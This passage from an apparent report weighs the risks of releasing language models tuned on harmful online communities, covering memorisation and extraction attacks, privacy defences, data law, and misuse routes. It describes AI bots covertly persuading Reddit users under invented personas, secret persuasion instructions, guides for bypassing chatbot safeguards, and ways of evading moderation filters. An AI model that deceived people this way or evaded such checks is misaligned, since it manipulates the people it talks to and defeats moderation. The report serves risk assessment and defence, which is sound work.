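A third check uses canaries, made-up secrets that testers add to the training data so they know exactly what to look for. The method comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). In one experiment, the researchers added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. The model they trained on it could complete the number from its first few digits.

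To run the test, a team might choose the sentence "my locker code is" followed by six random digits, which allows a million possible codes. It inserts some codes once and others five or twenty times, and trains a test copy of the model exactly as it will train the real one. It then has the model score all million versions of the sentence and ranks them from most to least likely. The result is a number called exposure:

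exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

With a million candidates, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. If the true code ranks first, log₂(1) is 0, so the exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, log₂(1,000) is about 10, so the exposure is about 10 bits. An attacker who tried codes in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses, compared with about 500,000 on average without the model. A model that had learned nothing about the code would typically rank it near the middle, so the exposure would be about 1 bit.

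Teams that cannot score every candidate can score a random sample, but a sample of 20,000 cannot measure an exposure above 14.3 bits. Even if a secret ranks first, the model may not write it unprompted. In *The Secret Sharer*, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model's most likely first digit was wrong.

Low exposure is weaker evidence than it looks. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, showed how much the result depends on the design of the test. With four-digit codes, for which the maximum is 13.3 bits, they found:

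- **Timing.** Moving eight appearances of a code from the start of training to the end raised its typical exposure from 3.3 to 6.8 bits in a small Qwen model.
- **Other canaries.** Codes that appeared four times in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, and the full 13.3 when some appeared more often.
- **Context.** When the training prompt already showed the code, GPT-OSS-20B merely learned to copy it, and exposure stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the prompt hid the code, exposure reached the maximum by 16.

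The finding about context applies to models built like the one from Chu and colleagues. Their prompts contain no information about the tweet that follows, so the model has to learn the tweet itself. Canaries for such a model should have the same layout, with the secret only in the response. A test that also put the secret in the prompt could make a model that leaks training data look safe.

### Testing for harmful know-how

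Near-copy searches, membership inference and canaries all test for particular strings, so they cannot measure how much harmful advice a model gives. To measure that, testers have to question the model. They could put the same questions to the tuned model and its base model, then have clinicians or specialists in extremism grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The eating-disorder forum questions that Wang, Chu and colleagues used would be a good place to start. Human graders are worth the expense because the AI grader in that study made errors.

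Tests should include separate questions on coded language. A model that can explain a coded term helps moderators, while one that can suggest a replacement for a blocked term also helps people evade moderation. Testers should score these abilities separately because a lab may want to share a model that has only the first.

### What the weights reveal

A hosted model usually returns only text, and its operator can limit and log the questions. Someone with the weights can ask as many questions as they like, measure the exact probability the model assigns to any text, and inspect its internal calculations. They can also make the same measurements on the public base model, and any difference must come from the fine-tuning.

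Suppose a base model predicts two posts equally well. After fine-tuning, its prediction error falls by a tenth on one post and by half on the other. The second post, or a very similar one, was probably in the fine-tuning data. Ran and colleagues found that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model in this way consistently made membership inference stronger. They also note that an adapter's files or model card normally name the base model, so releasing only the adapter does not hide it.

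Attackers can also use a model's weights to approximate its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version, then searches public text for documents that would shift the base model in the same direction. In a test on sorting news stories, a model trained on the real data scored 88%. One trained on 1,000 passages the method picked from Wikipedia scored 80%, against 65% for passages picked at random. The method finds substitutes for the original posts, so it threatens members' privacy less than the title might suggest. But if the weights are published, keeping the posts secret will not stop others from assembling similar training data.

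The weights can also reveal what the training data was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference could be decoded into words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding more of that difference to a model's activity as it wrote made it produce text resembling its training data. An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

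A lab therefore can't conceal which forum it studied just by leaving the name out of the model card. In the experiments, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Chu and colleagues' training data includes at least five general examples for every tweet, which may have a similar effect.

Training data can still leak from a hosted model. Noor and colleagues' attacker saw only the text the models generated and recovered nearly all of the most repeated details from some of them, but needed to know the words that came before each detail.

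### Reducing memorisation

Removing duplicate posts from the training data is the obvious first step in reducing memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports that models trained on data containing duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. The tuned model may then use the community's slogans less often than members do, but this is a small drawback. A search for duplicate posts will also miss a phone number that appears in twenty differently worded posts.

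Developers can also remove the passages that a model is most likely to memorise from the training data. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these from the base model alone. Removing the riskiest 10% eliminated almost all memorisation of web text and books, with little effect on performance. On chat logs, which are closer to forum posts, it only reduced the memorisation rate from 4.9% to 2.9%.

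Changes to the training process also reduce memorisation. In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, stopping training early cut Llama 3 8B's memorisation from 18.0% to 8.1%, but lowered task performance by 8.7 points. Penalising the model for becoming too confident about short phrases worked better, cutting memorisation to 5.4% and lowering performance by 4.5 points.

Further training is a poor way to remove memorised text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that when researchers fine-tuned Meditron-7B, a medical model, it still held about 70% of the exact passages it had memorised earlier. A lab that adds safety training to a community-tuned model should repeat its extraction tests rather than assume that the posts are gone.

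Pseudonymising means replacing names, handles and other direct identifiers with neutral labels. Chu and colleagues anonymised the tweets they used before training and removed links, mentions and hashtags. This prevents a model from learning a username, but the rest of the post stays as the member wrote it. If the model repeats a distinctive sentence, anyone can search for it online and may find the account. Chu and colleagues warn that someone could also identify members by combining the diagnoses, weights and personal struggles in their tweets.

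### Private training and its guarantee

Differential privacy mathematically limits what a model reveals about any one record. In the usual method, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

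The guarantee is easier to judge as a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker must guess whether a record was in the training data, with even odds. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the highest possible success rate, which is 88.1% when epsilon is 2. The same formula gives the other values here, with a negligible allowance for failure.

| Epsilon | Highest success rate the guarantee allows |
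|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (guessing) |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The formal guarantee at an epsilon of 5 is very weak, then, but the protection was much better in practice. Noor and colleagues trained four models at this setting and recovered none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. Membership inference was also close to guessing. These results cover only the attacks they tried, though, and a stronger attack might succeed. The formal guarantee also applies to single records, so it is far weaker for a member who wrote 50 of the posts. A lab working with forum data should therefore calculate epsilon per person.

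Private training can severely reduce a model's performance. On a three-way reasoning task where guessing scores about 33%, it lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2 2B's from 87% to 74%. Ran and colleagues also found that private training did not preserve their models' usefulness. They had better results from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and from leaving certain layers untrained, but neither method guarantees privacy.

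*PACZero* offers a different guarantee with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It divides a pool of records into many overlapping halves, secretly picks one half to train on, and limits what the model reveals about which half was picked. One version reveals nothing about the choice, yet scored within two points of a comparable non-private method on standard language tasks. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows everything in the pool, so it does not cover the secrecy of the posts themselves and is a poor fit for a forum where merely being in the pool is sensitive.

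None of these methods removes the harmful style. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any single post, but the model can still learn what many posts have in common, such as contempt for women on an incel forum or praise for extreme thinness in a pro-eating-disorder community. Even a perfectly private model could still write such content on request. Private training may also remove useful information, because the noise it adds makes rare coded terms that moderators need to recognise harder to learn than common insults.

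### Consent, deleted posts and data protection

Forum members rarely agree to have their posts used this way. Chu and colleagues note that many of the tweets came from people who assumed they were anonymous. They criticise systems that diagnose individuals from their posts without permission, and argue that studying the whole community avoids the problem. That is a fair defence of their conclusions, which are about groups, but a less convincing one of the model, which learned from individual members' exact words. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that members who expect such monitoring may censor themselves or leave, and so lose the support that drew them there.

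The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats much of this material as especially sensitive. Posts about a person's eating disorder are health data, and posts on a white-supremacist forum can reveal political opinions. Processing either kind requires a specific legal justification, even for research.

Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether the trained model also contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store any. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, rejected that as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must decide case by case and consider all the means that anyone is reasonably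 likely to use. They can also consider the developer's tests for membership inference and memorised text.

A lab that wants to call its model anonymous needs extraction results to support the claim. A model that can reproduce 18% of its training passages would be hard to call anonymous if those passages include personal details. Publishing the weights makes the claim harder to defend, because the lab must consider everyone who might download them and every attack that the base model makes possible. If the model contains personal data, people who download it may have legal duties of their own.

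When members delete their accounts after recovering, copies of their posts remain in the researcher's dataset, and they may not know these copies exist. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except where erasure would seriously impair research. A lab can go further than the law requires by periodically checking which posts are still online, removing the rest from its dataset and retraining, which takes little compute for a model like Chu and colleagues'. But retraining does not change copies of the old weights that others have already downloaded.

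## Judging whether the model could spread harmful content

A model that leaks none of its training posts can still write new ones in the same style. This creates a risk of amplification, which means using a model to produce or spread more harmful content than people would without it. Someone with a released text generator could post automatically, recruit or encourage people in private chat, write coded posts that moderators miss, or harass a chosen victim. To reach anyone, they would also need accounts, an audience or a way to contact the victim.

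### The 2019 experiment on extremist models

Researchers were fine-tuning language models on extremist text three years before GPT-4chan. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and gave a few partners early access to study misuse. One partner was the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Its results appear in an appendix to the GPT-2 release report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

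The Middlebury researchers assembled four sets of texts. The white-supremacist set included the manifestos of five far-right attackers, and the jihadist set held several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State. The Marxist-Leninist set included works by Lenin and Mao, and the anarchist set had 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set for 500 epochs, which they said they chose to prevent overfitting. That is surprising, because repeated passes over a small dataset encourage memorisation, and Chu and colleagues used three epochs.

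The researchers generated about 50 texts from each model, all beginning with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They extended each text three times, using the last sentence of the latest output as the next prompt, and joined the four pieces. To check whether the texts matched the ideology, they compared the most distinctive words from each model and used software to sort the texts by topic.

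The generated texts mostly separated along ideological lines, and each model used the vocabulary of its sources. One sorting method found clear topics for anti-capitalism, anti-imperialism and Islamism but not for right-wing extremism. The white-supremacist model once generated a call for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto describes its opponents' arguments before rebutting them. These tests cannot distinguish new propaganda from near-copies of the manifestos, which would have scored just as well. They also did not measure whether the texts influenced readers.

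The researchers then tried GROVER, a detector built to recognise machine-written news. It had never seen text from the fine-tuned models, and it labelled far less of that text as machine-written than it did ordinary GPT-2 output. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so the researchers argued that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be reason to suspect a network of accounts. That works only if false alarms are much rarer. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts would flag ten in every thousand from a network of human writers, which is too close to the ten or twenty it would flag from a network posting the models' text.

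OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and found no direct misuse of GPT-2. Some people talked about misusing it, but they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the first release and warned that governments and other skilled groups would be harder to observe. The finding is old, and a hobbyist can now fine-tune a much better model in an afternoon.

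### Automated posting

To post automatically on most sites, a misuser needs accounts that survive the platform's defences. Kilcher's bots did not need accounts, because 4chan lets people post without them. The best evidence from an ordinary platform comes from a covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum has almost four million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

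The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a community-tuned model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

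The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After the team excluded posts that had since been deleted, 478 remained.

| Source of reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised models | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic models | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-tuned model | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The community-tuned model did worst of the three, so writing like the community did not make its arguments more persuasive. The comparison is imperfect because the other two conditions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o. A forum that rewards polite argument is also very different from an incel forum, where sounding like a member may matter more.

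The gap between machines and humans probably overstates the danger. The human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even people who wrote one quick line, while each machine reply was chosen over 15 others. Posters had also asked for counterarguments, and a delta does not show that a change of mind lasted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%.

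The bots also claimed false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among their personas. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed it in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% of the 1,532 comments claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas more for invented life stories than for good arguments.

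According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. But 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. Platforms can look for suspicious behaviour as well as suspicious text. Solaiman and colleagues mention the time someone takes to write, the number of accounts sharing an internet address and the links between users. A better model does not hide these signs. A misuser would have to keep buying or building accounts, though 34 were enough to post more than 1,500 comments.

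The study drew much the same ethical objections as Kilcher's bots, but this time a university ethics committee had given approval. The lead researcher received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university at first defended publication, then told the outlet that the results would not be published. The moderators did not object to OpenAI's tests, which had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. A laboratory can test a community-tuned model the same way.

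An organisation that already has an audience can spread a model's output without fake accounts. Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI* reports that Arya, a chatbot that the far-right social network Gab runs on X, has posted tens of thousands of replies to users who tag it. That count doesn't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* calls Gab AI a fringe tool, even though a group that campaigns against antisemitism has good reason to take it seriously.

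### Recruitment and encouragement in private chat

Someone misusing a model in private chat needs people who are willing to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary assistant throughout. A third also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

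Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The secret campaign failed mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but the share still reached only 60%.

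These results are reassuring about a chatbot that hides its purpose, but less so about one that people seek out. Someone who starts a chat with an openly pro-anorexia or white-supremacist character has already chosen the subject, so the conversation is more like the open one in the experiment. But the participants discussed an economic policy that few of them cared much about, and the researchers measured the larger effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test where participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks. Neither result shows that a chatbot can draw someone into violence or an eating disorder.

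Extremist chatbots exist. *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* (Gilbert) reports that Gab launched almost 100 chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler. Gab's written instructions for its chatbot Arya were to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", so Gab could set the chatbot's views with a prompt. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes a more specialised example, which the counter-extremism company Moonshot found through its monitoring. "Freemanbot" offers legal advice to sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary law does not bind them. Neves is concerned that bad advice could bring them into conflict with the courts and deepen their sense of grievance, but this is not a documented outcome.

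Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) reports on an early-stage project to build a Nazi chatbot with a game and possibly cryptocurrency funding. The project appears to target recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. The journal presents the project as a warning sign and gives no evidence that it has recruited anyone.

Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, has warned of a "terrorist chatbot" that draws lonely users into extreme beliefs. Hall chatted with a character on the app Character.AI that its creator described as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. Allen adds that Hall was careful not to suggest that the threat had already materialised.

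The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, has tested chatbots more systematically. Its *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) examined how general and companion chatbots respond to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants as conversations move from first exposure through reinforcement to possible action. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that the companion chatbot Nomi stopped defending feminism after ten exchanges, while Claude repeatedly recognised where the conversation was heading. The tests show what chatbots will say to a researcher playing a part, but do not measure how such conversations affect real users' beliefs.

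For eating disorders, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases and tests of what chatbots say. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its support chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight-loss advice. The general models that Wang, Chu and colleagues tested also gave risky answers to questions from an eating-disorder forum. More broadly, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms that correlated with chatbot use, often among people seeking intimacy or mental health support. People in distress may be more likely to turn to chatbots, so the correlation doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

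Private chat is probably the most worrying way a pro-eating-disorder model could spread harmful content. Someone could put the model behind a simple chat page and post the link on a pro-eating-disorder forum. They would not need to persuade members to take an interest, because members already look online for company and weight-loss tips. The page would be cheap to run, and no moderator would see the conversations.

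### Coded language that moderation misses

A community-tuned generator may write posts that get past a moderation filter because the filter does not recognize code words such as "roping". This problem differs from the one in the GROVER test, where GROVER classified text as human- or machine-written. A moderation filter classifies text as harmful or harmless, whoever wrote it.

The evidence that a model tuned on a harmful community would help posts evade filters is indirect. Filters miss coded language, and tuned models can imitate it, so their posts should get through more often than a general model's. But members already write coded posts without a model. The model is more useful to an outsider who wants to pass as a member, or to someone who wants thousands of different versions of one message. Either would still need accounts, and the platform could catch them by how those accounts behave.

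The advantage also fades with time, because communities keep changing their terms and a model learns only those in its training data. The tweets in Chu and colleagues' training data end in March 2023, so their models haven't learned any terms coined since. Moderators may have learned the older terms by the time someone misuses the model.

Before release, a laboratory can test this route by running posts from the tuned model, the base model and real members through several moderation tools, and having specialists judge which posts are harmful. If the tools miss 40% of the tuned model's harmful posts and 15% of the base model's, tuning has made the text harder to catch. If they also miss 40% of the members' harmful posts, the model's posts are no harder to moderate than the forum's.

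### Harassment

Harassers need a victim, a way to reach them and often some private information to use against them. The tools now on sale to violent networks concentrate on getting that information. On extremist Telegram channels, Neves found one tool whose makers said it could "dox in seconds", meaning find and expose someone's personal details. The makers of another, still in development, promised AI agents that control malicious software on victims' computers and a chat assistant that searches databases for victims. Neves did not test these claims.

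Many of the buyers belong to the Com, a loose network that mixes cybercrime with sexual extortion and violence. Neves reports that cases linked to it have harmed or killed at least 5,040 people or organisations in the past five years. The figure covers all of the network's activities, so it is little help in estimating harm from AI. Neves also found that extremists are still well behind cybercriminals in using AI, and mainly use it for translation, propaganda and, more recently, planning attacks.

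None of these tools depends on writing like a forum member. A community-tuned model could help a harasser send more abuse, with more variety. A pro-eating-disorder model could help someone write cruel messages that a person in recovery would find hard to ignore. This is plausible but not a documented case. Filters for obvious insults might miss such messages, especially if they read as friendly advice.

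Extremists' documented use of AI mostly involves general commercial products. Sovereign citizens split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and swap prompts, and 4chan users trade guides to bypassing chatbot safeguards to make sexual images of real people. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* covers a study that found safety filters do not reliably prevent misuse by terrorist groups. However, covert groups can hide which tools they use, and few people are looking for misuse of small community-tuned models.

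### Harm that nobody intends

A released model can also harm people even when all its users mean well, because fine-tuning changes behaviour the developer was not trying to change. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models for one epoch on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count toxic replies. The share of toxic replies rose from 1.1% to 8.8% for Google's Gemma-2B-IT but fell slightly for Llama 2, from 6.3% to 5.8%. It rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for the other four models.

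Variants that others had published on Hugging Face were just as hard to predict. A Llama 2 variant altered to refuse less gave toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts, but a Gemma 2 variant altered for the same purpose did so for only 0.8%. None of the published variants came with safety test results.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that training a model on one harmless-looking subject can shift its politics on other subjects. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer them from a right-leaning and a left-leaning point of view, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. Other datasets covered business advice, personnel policy, music and food safety. They checked the answers, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation screening. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset for four epochs.

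To measure the effect, an AI judge scored each model's answers from 0 to 1 on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. The shift is the tuned model's average score minus the original model's, so a negative number means the tuned model moved to the right.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
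| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Personnel advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Some answers were extreme. One from a model trained on right-leaning economics attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans to genes, and one from a left-leaning model defended political violence. On prompts designed to draw out far-right views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28, and a model trained on 100 answers that favoured country music scored 0.65.

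Those prompts were leading, so ordinary users would see such answers less often. The effect was also much smaller in Gemma 3, an open-weight model, at −0.04 and +0.09 for the two economics sets. On an outside survey of political opinions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.05 before training, 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training, which are only small changes. But judges from three other AI families closely agreed with the original judge, and the shift also appeared in multiple-choice tests that needed no judge.

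The food-safety results are the most relevant to diet communities. Graham and colleagues scored how firmly each model pushed back when a user described a dangerous delusion. The original model scored 0.74 and a model trained on false health claims scored 0.10. Even a model trained on accurate facts in the tone of a wellness magazine scored only 0.58. The keto and healthy-lifestyle models, which look the safest to release of Chu and colleagues' six, could have the same weakness. They need safety tests as much as the pro-eating-disorder model does, and the tests should cover much more than food and weight.

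Mixing in general training data only partly reduced the political shift. With equal amounts of general and economics examples, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model differed in only two. Chu and colleagues used a much larger share of general examples, which may protect their models better, but only testing would show whether it does. Graham and colleagues also found a check that takes little compute and can be run before fine-tuning. Putting five training examples in the original model's prompt usually showed the direction in which fine-tuning would shift it, though it often failed to predict the size of the shift. They published their training data but kept the weights private to limit misuse.

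### Copies that lose their warnings

People who download a model may never see its maker's warnings. Anyone can compress the weights so the model runs on a cheaper computer, or merge them with another model's, and then publish the result under a new name with only the warnings they choose to include. Such copies are common. When Hawkins and colleagues searched for popular variants of well-known models, many of the top results were compressed versions.

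Assistant_Pepe 8B, a model trained on 4chan, has already been merged into another model, *nyxvox_05_urp_8B*, by a user called Mirielz. The merged model's page describes a merge of models based on Llama 3.1 8B and credits Assistant_Pepe 8B as one source, but it has no content warning and does not mention 4chan. The model also comes with the installer for an offline assistant called NyxVox, so people can use it without visiting the page. Merging may have made it sound less like 4chan, and nothing on the page suggests that the assistant has hurt anyone, but a user who got an abusive answer would have little chance of working out why.

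A developer can't recall or correct copies of a released model after finding a fault, so before release it is safer to assume that some users will encounter the model under a different name and with no explanation.

### Misuse of classifiers

Classifiers raise different concerns because people can use them to monitor others or avoid detection, rather than to write abuse. A classifier that spots pro-eating-disorder posts could help a clinic find people who need support, or help an employer find applicants to reject. To misuse a classifier against someone, a person or institution needs that person's posts and some power over that person, and a school or government agency may have both.

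General models can already profile people without a specialized classifier. The Zurich team's system guessed Reddit users' ethnicity and politics from their old posts, without their knowledge. A classifier tuned on harmful communities would add finer judgments, such as whether someone writes like an incel or like a person with an eating disorder, and a wrong judgment of that kind could do much more damage.

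Such errors are likely because harmful posts are rare. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested models on offensive posts in Danish. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses offensive posts or flags innocent ones. The best score was 0.84 when half of the test posts were offensive. When only 13% were offensive, as in the original collection, it fell to 0.70 for a model trained on balanced data and 0.62 for one trained on the natural mix. They cite an estimate that only 2–3% of Twitter posts on a typical day are hateful.

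Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, of which 250 are hateful, it would correctly flag 225 and wrongly flag about 488, so more than two-thirds of the flagged posts would be harmless. A moderator who reads each one can discard the mistakes, but if the system automatically reported them to an employer or the police, people would be wrongly accused. The mistakes may also affect some people more than others, since Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite research in which language models often misclassified harmless mentions of social groups as hateful. People who discuss their own recovery, or quote abuse to condemn it, could be especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

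Classifiers can also help writers avoid detection. Someone could draft a post 16 times, as the Zurich system did, and publish the version that the classifier rates least harmful. OpenAI accepted a similar risk in 2019 when it released a detector for GPT-2 text, which Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged could help adversaries evade detection. A writer with a downloaded classifier can test as many drafts as they like unnoticed, whereas the operator of a hosted one can limit checks and look for people who keep submitting slight variations of the same post. Testing drafts this way works best when the platform uses the same classifier, but it may partly work against a different one, because classifiers trained on similar posts are likely to miss some of the same harmful content.

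## Weighing the added risk against the research value

People can already do most of what someone might misuse a community-tuned model for without one, such as writing abuse or finding others to fast with. Marginal risk is the harm that releasing the model would add. To estimate it, a lab has to compare the likely outcomes of publishing the model and of withholding it. The lab has to assess research value the same way, because moderators and researchers also have alternatives to the model.

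### The marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a six-step method from computer security. Suppose a lab is considering releasing a model that generates pro-eating-disorder content, and someone might make it available through a public chat page.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it could be one forum member with a home computer and a free weekend.
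2. Establish the risk that exists without the release. Members already swap fasting tips, and general chatbots sometimes give risky answers.
3. List the existing defences. Forum moderators can delete links to the page, but nobody moderates the private chats.
4. Work out what the release adds. The member saves the work of building a model and may get a more convincing one than they could have made.
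5. Ask how easily others could counter the addition. A web host can take the page down, but the member can move it or pass the file on.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The largest one here is how much such chats would worsen anyone's illness.

The first step is easy to do vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists six attributes to specify: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the list works here too. A finished model mostly saves technical work, so it would be less help to a harassment network that already has accounts and technical help than to a forum member who knows the community intimately and has plenty of time but can't program.

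Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. For one, automated searches for software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment from early 2024 may no longer hold, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents finding previously unknown flaws.

Their other case, sexual images made without the subject's consent, is a closer parallel to community-tuned models. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk, because fine-tuned models let people with no editing skill make them of a chosen person. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that cracking down on models tailored for this abuse was feasible and justified. A community-tuned generator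 is also tailored, although its makers have a legitimate purpose.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their method and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They acknowledged that the method does not cover unforeseen risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or provide a way to weigh benefits against risks.

Later critics have focused on the baseline against which added risk is measured. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that considering marginal risk helps keep precautions in proportion, but warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. If ten releases each cut the effort needed for some kind of abuse by 10%, none looks important, but together they cut it by 65%. A new model trained on 4chan posts may seem almost harmless compared with those hobbyists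 have already published, and releasing it will make the next one seem even less harmful.

A lab cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers gave it as a reason to rely more on comparison with other models, and tested their open model against DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a reason not to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones, which it calls a "slippery slope". The second argument is stronger for dangers such as biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. For a small model that generates hateful posts, a lab can reasonably compare what people could do with it to what they could do with existing models and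 to what they could do without AI.

A comparison with what is already available also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds little risk if the same capability is easy to get elsewhere, but points out that a check on release day does not show how much harm will follow, partly because others can fine-tune the model further.

### What a release saves a misuser

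Chu and colleagues trained each community's model for three hours on four H100 chips, or 12 chip-hours. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, training one model would cost about $35, and training all six would cost about $212.

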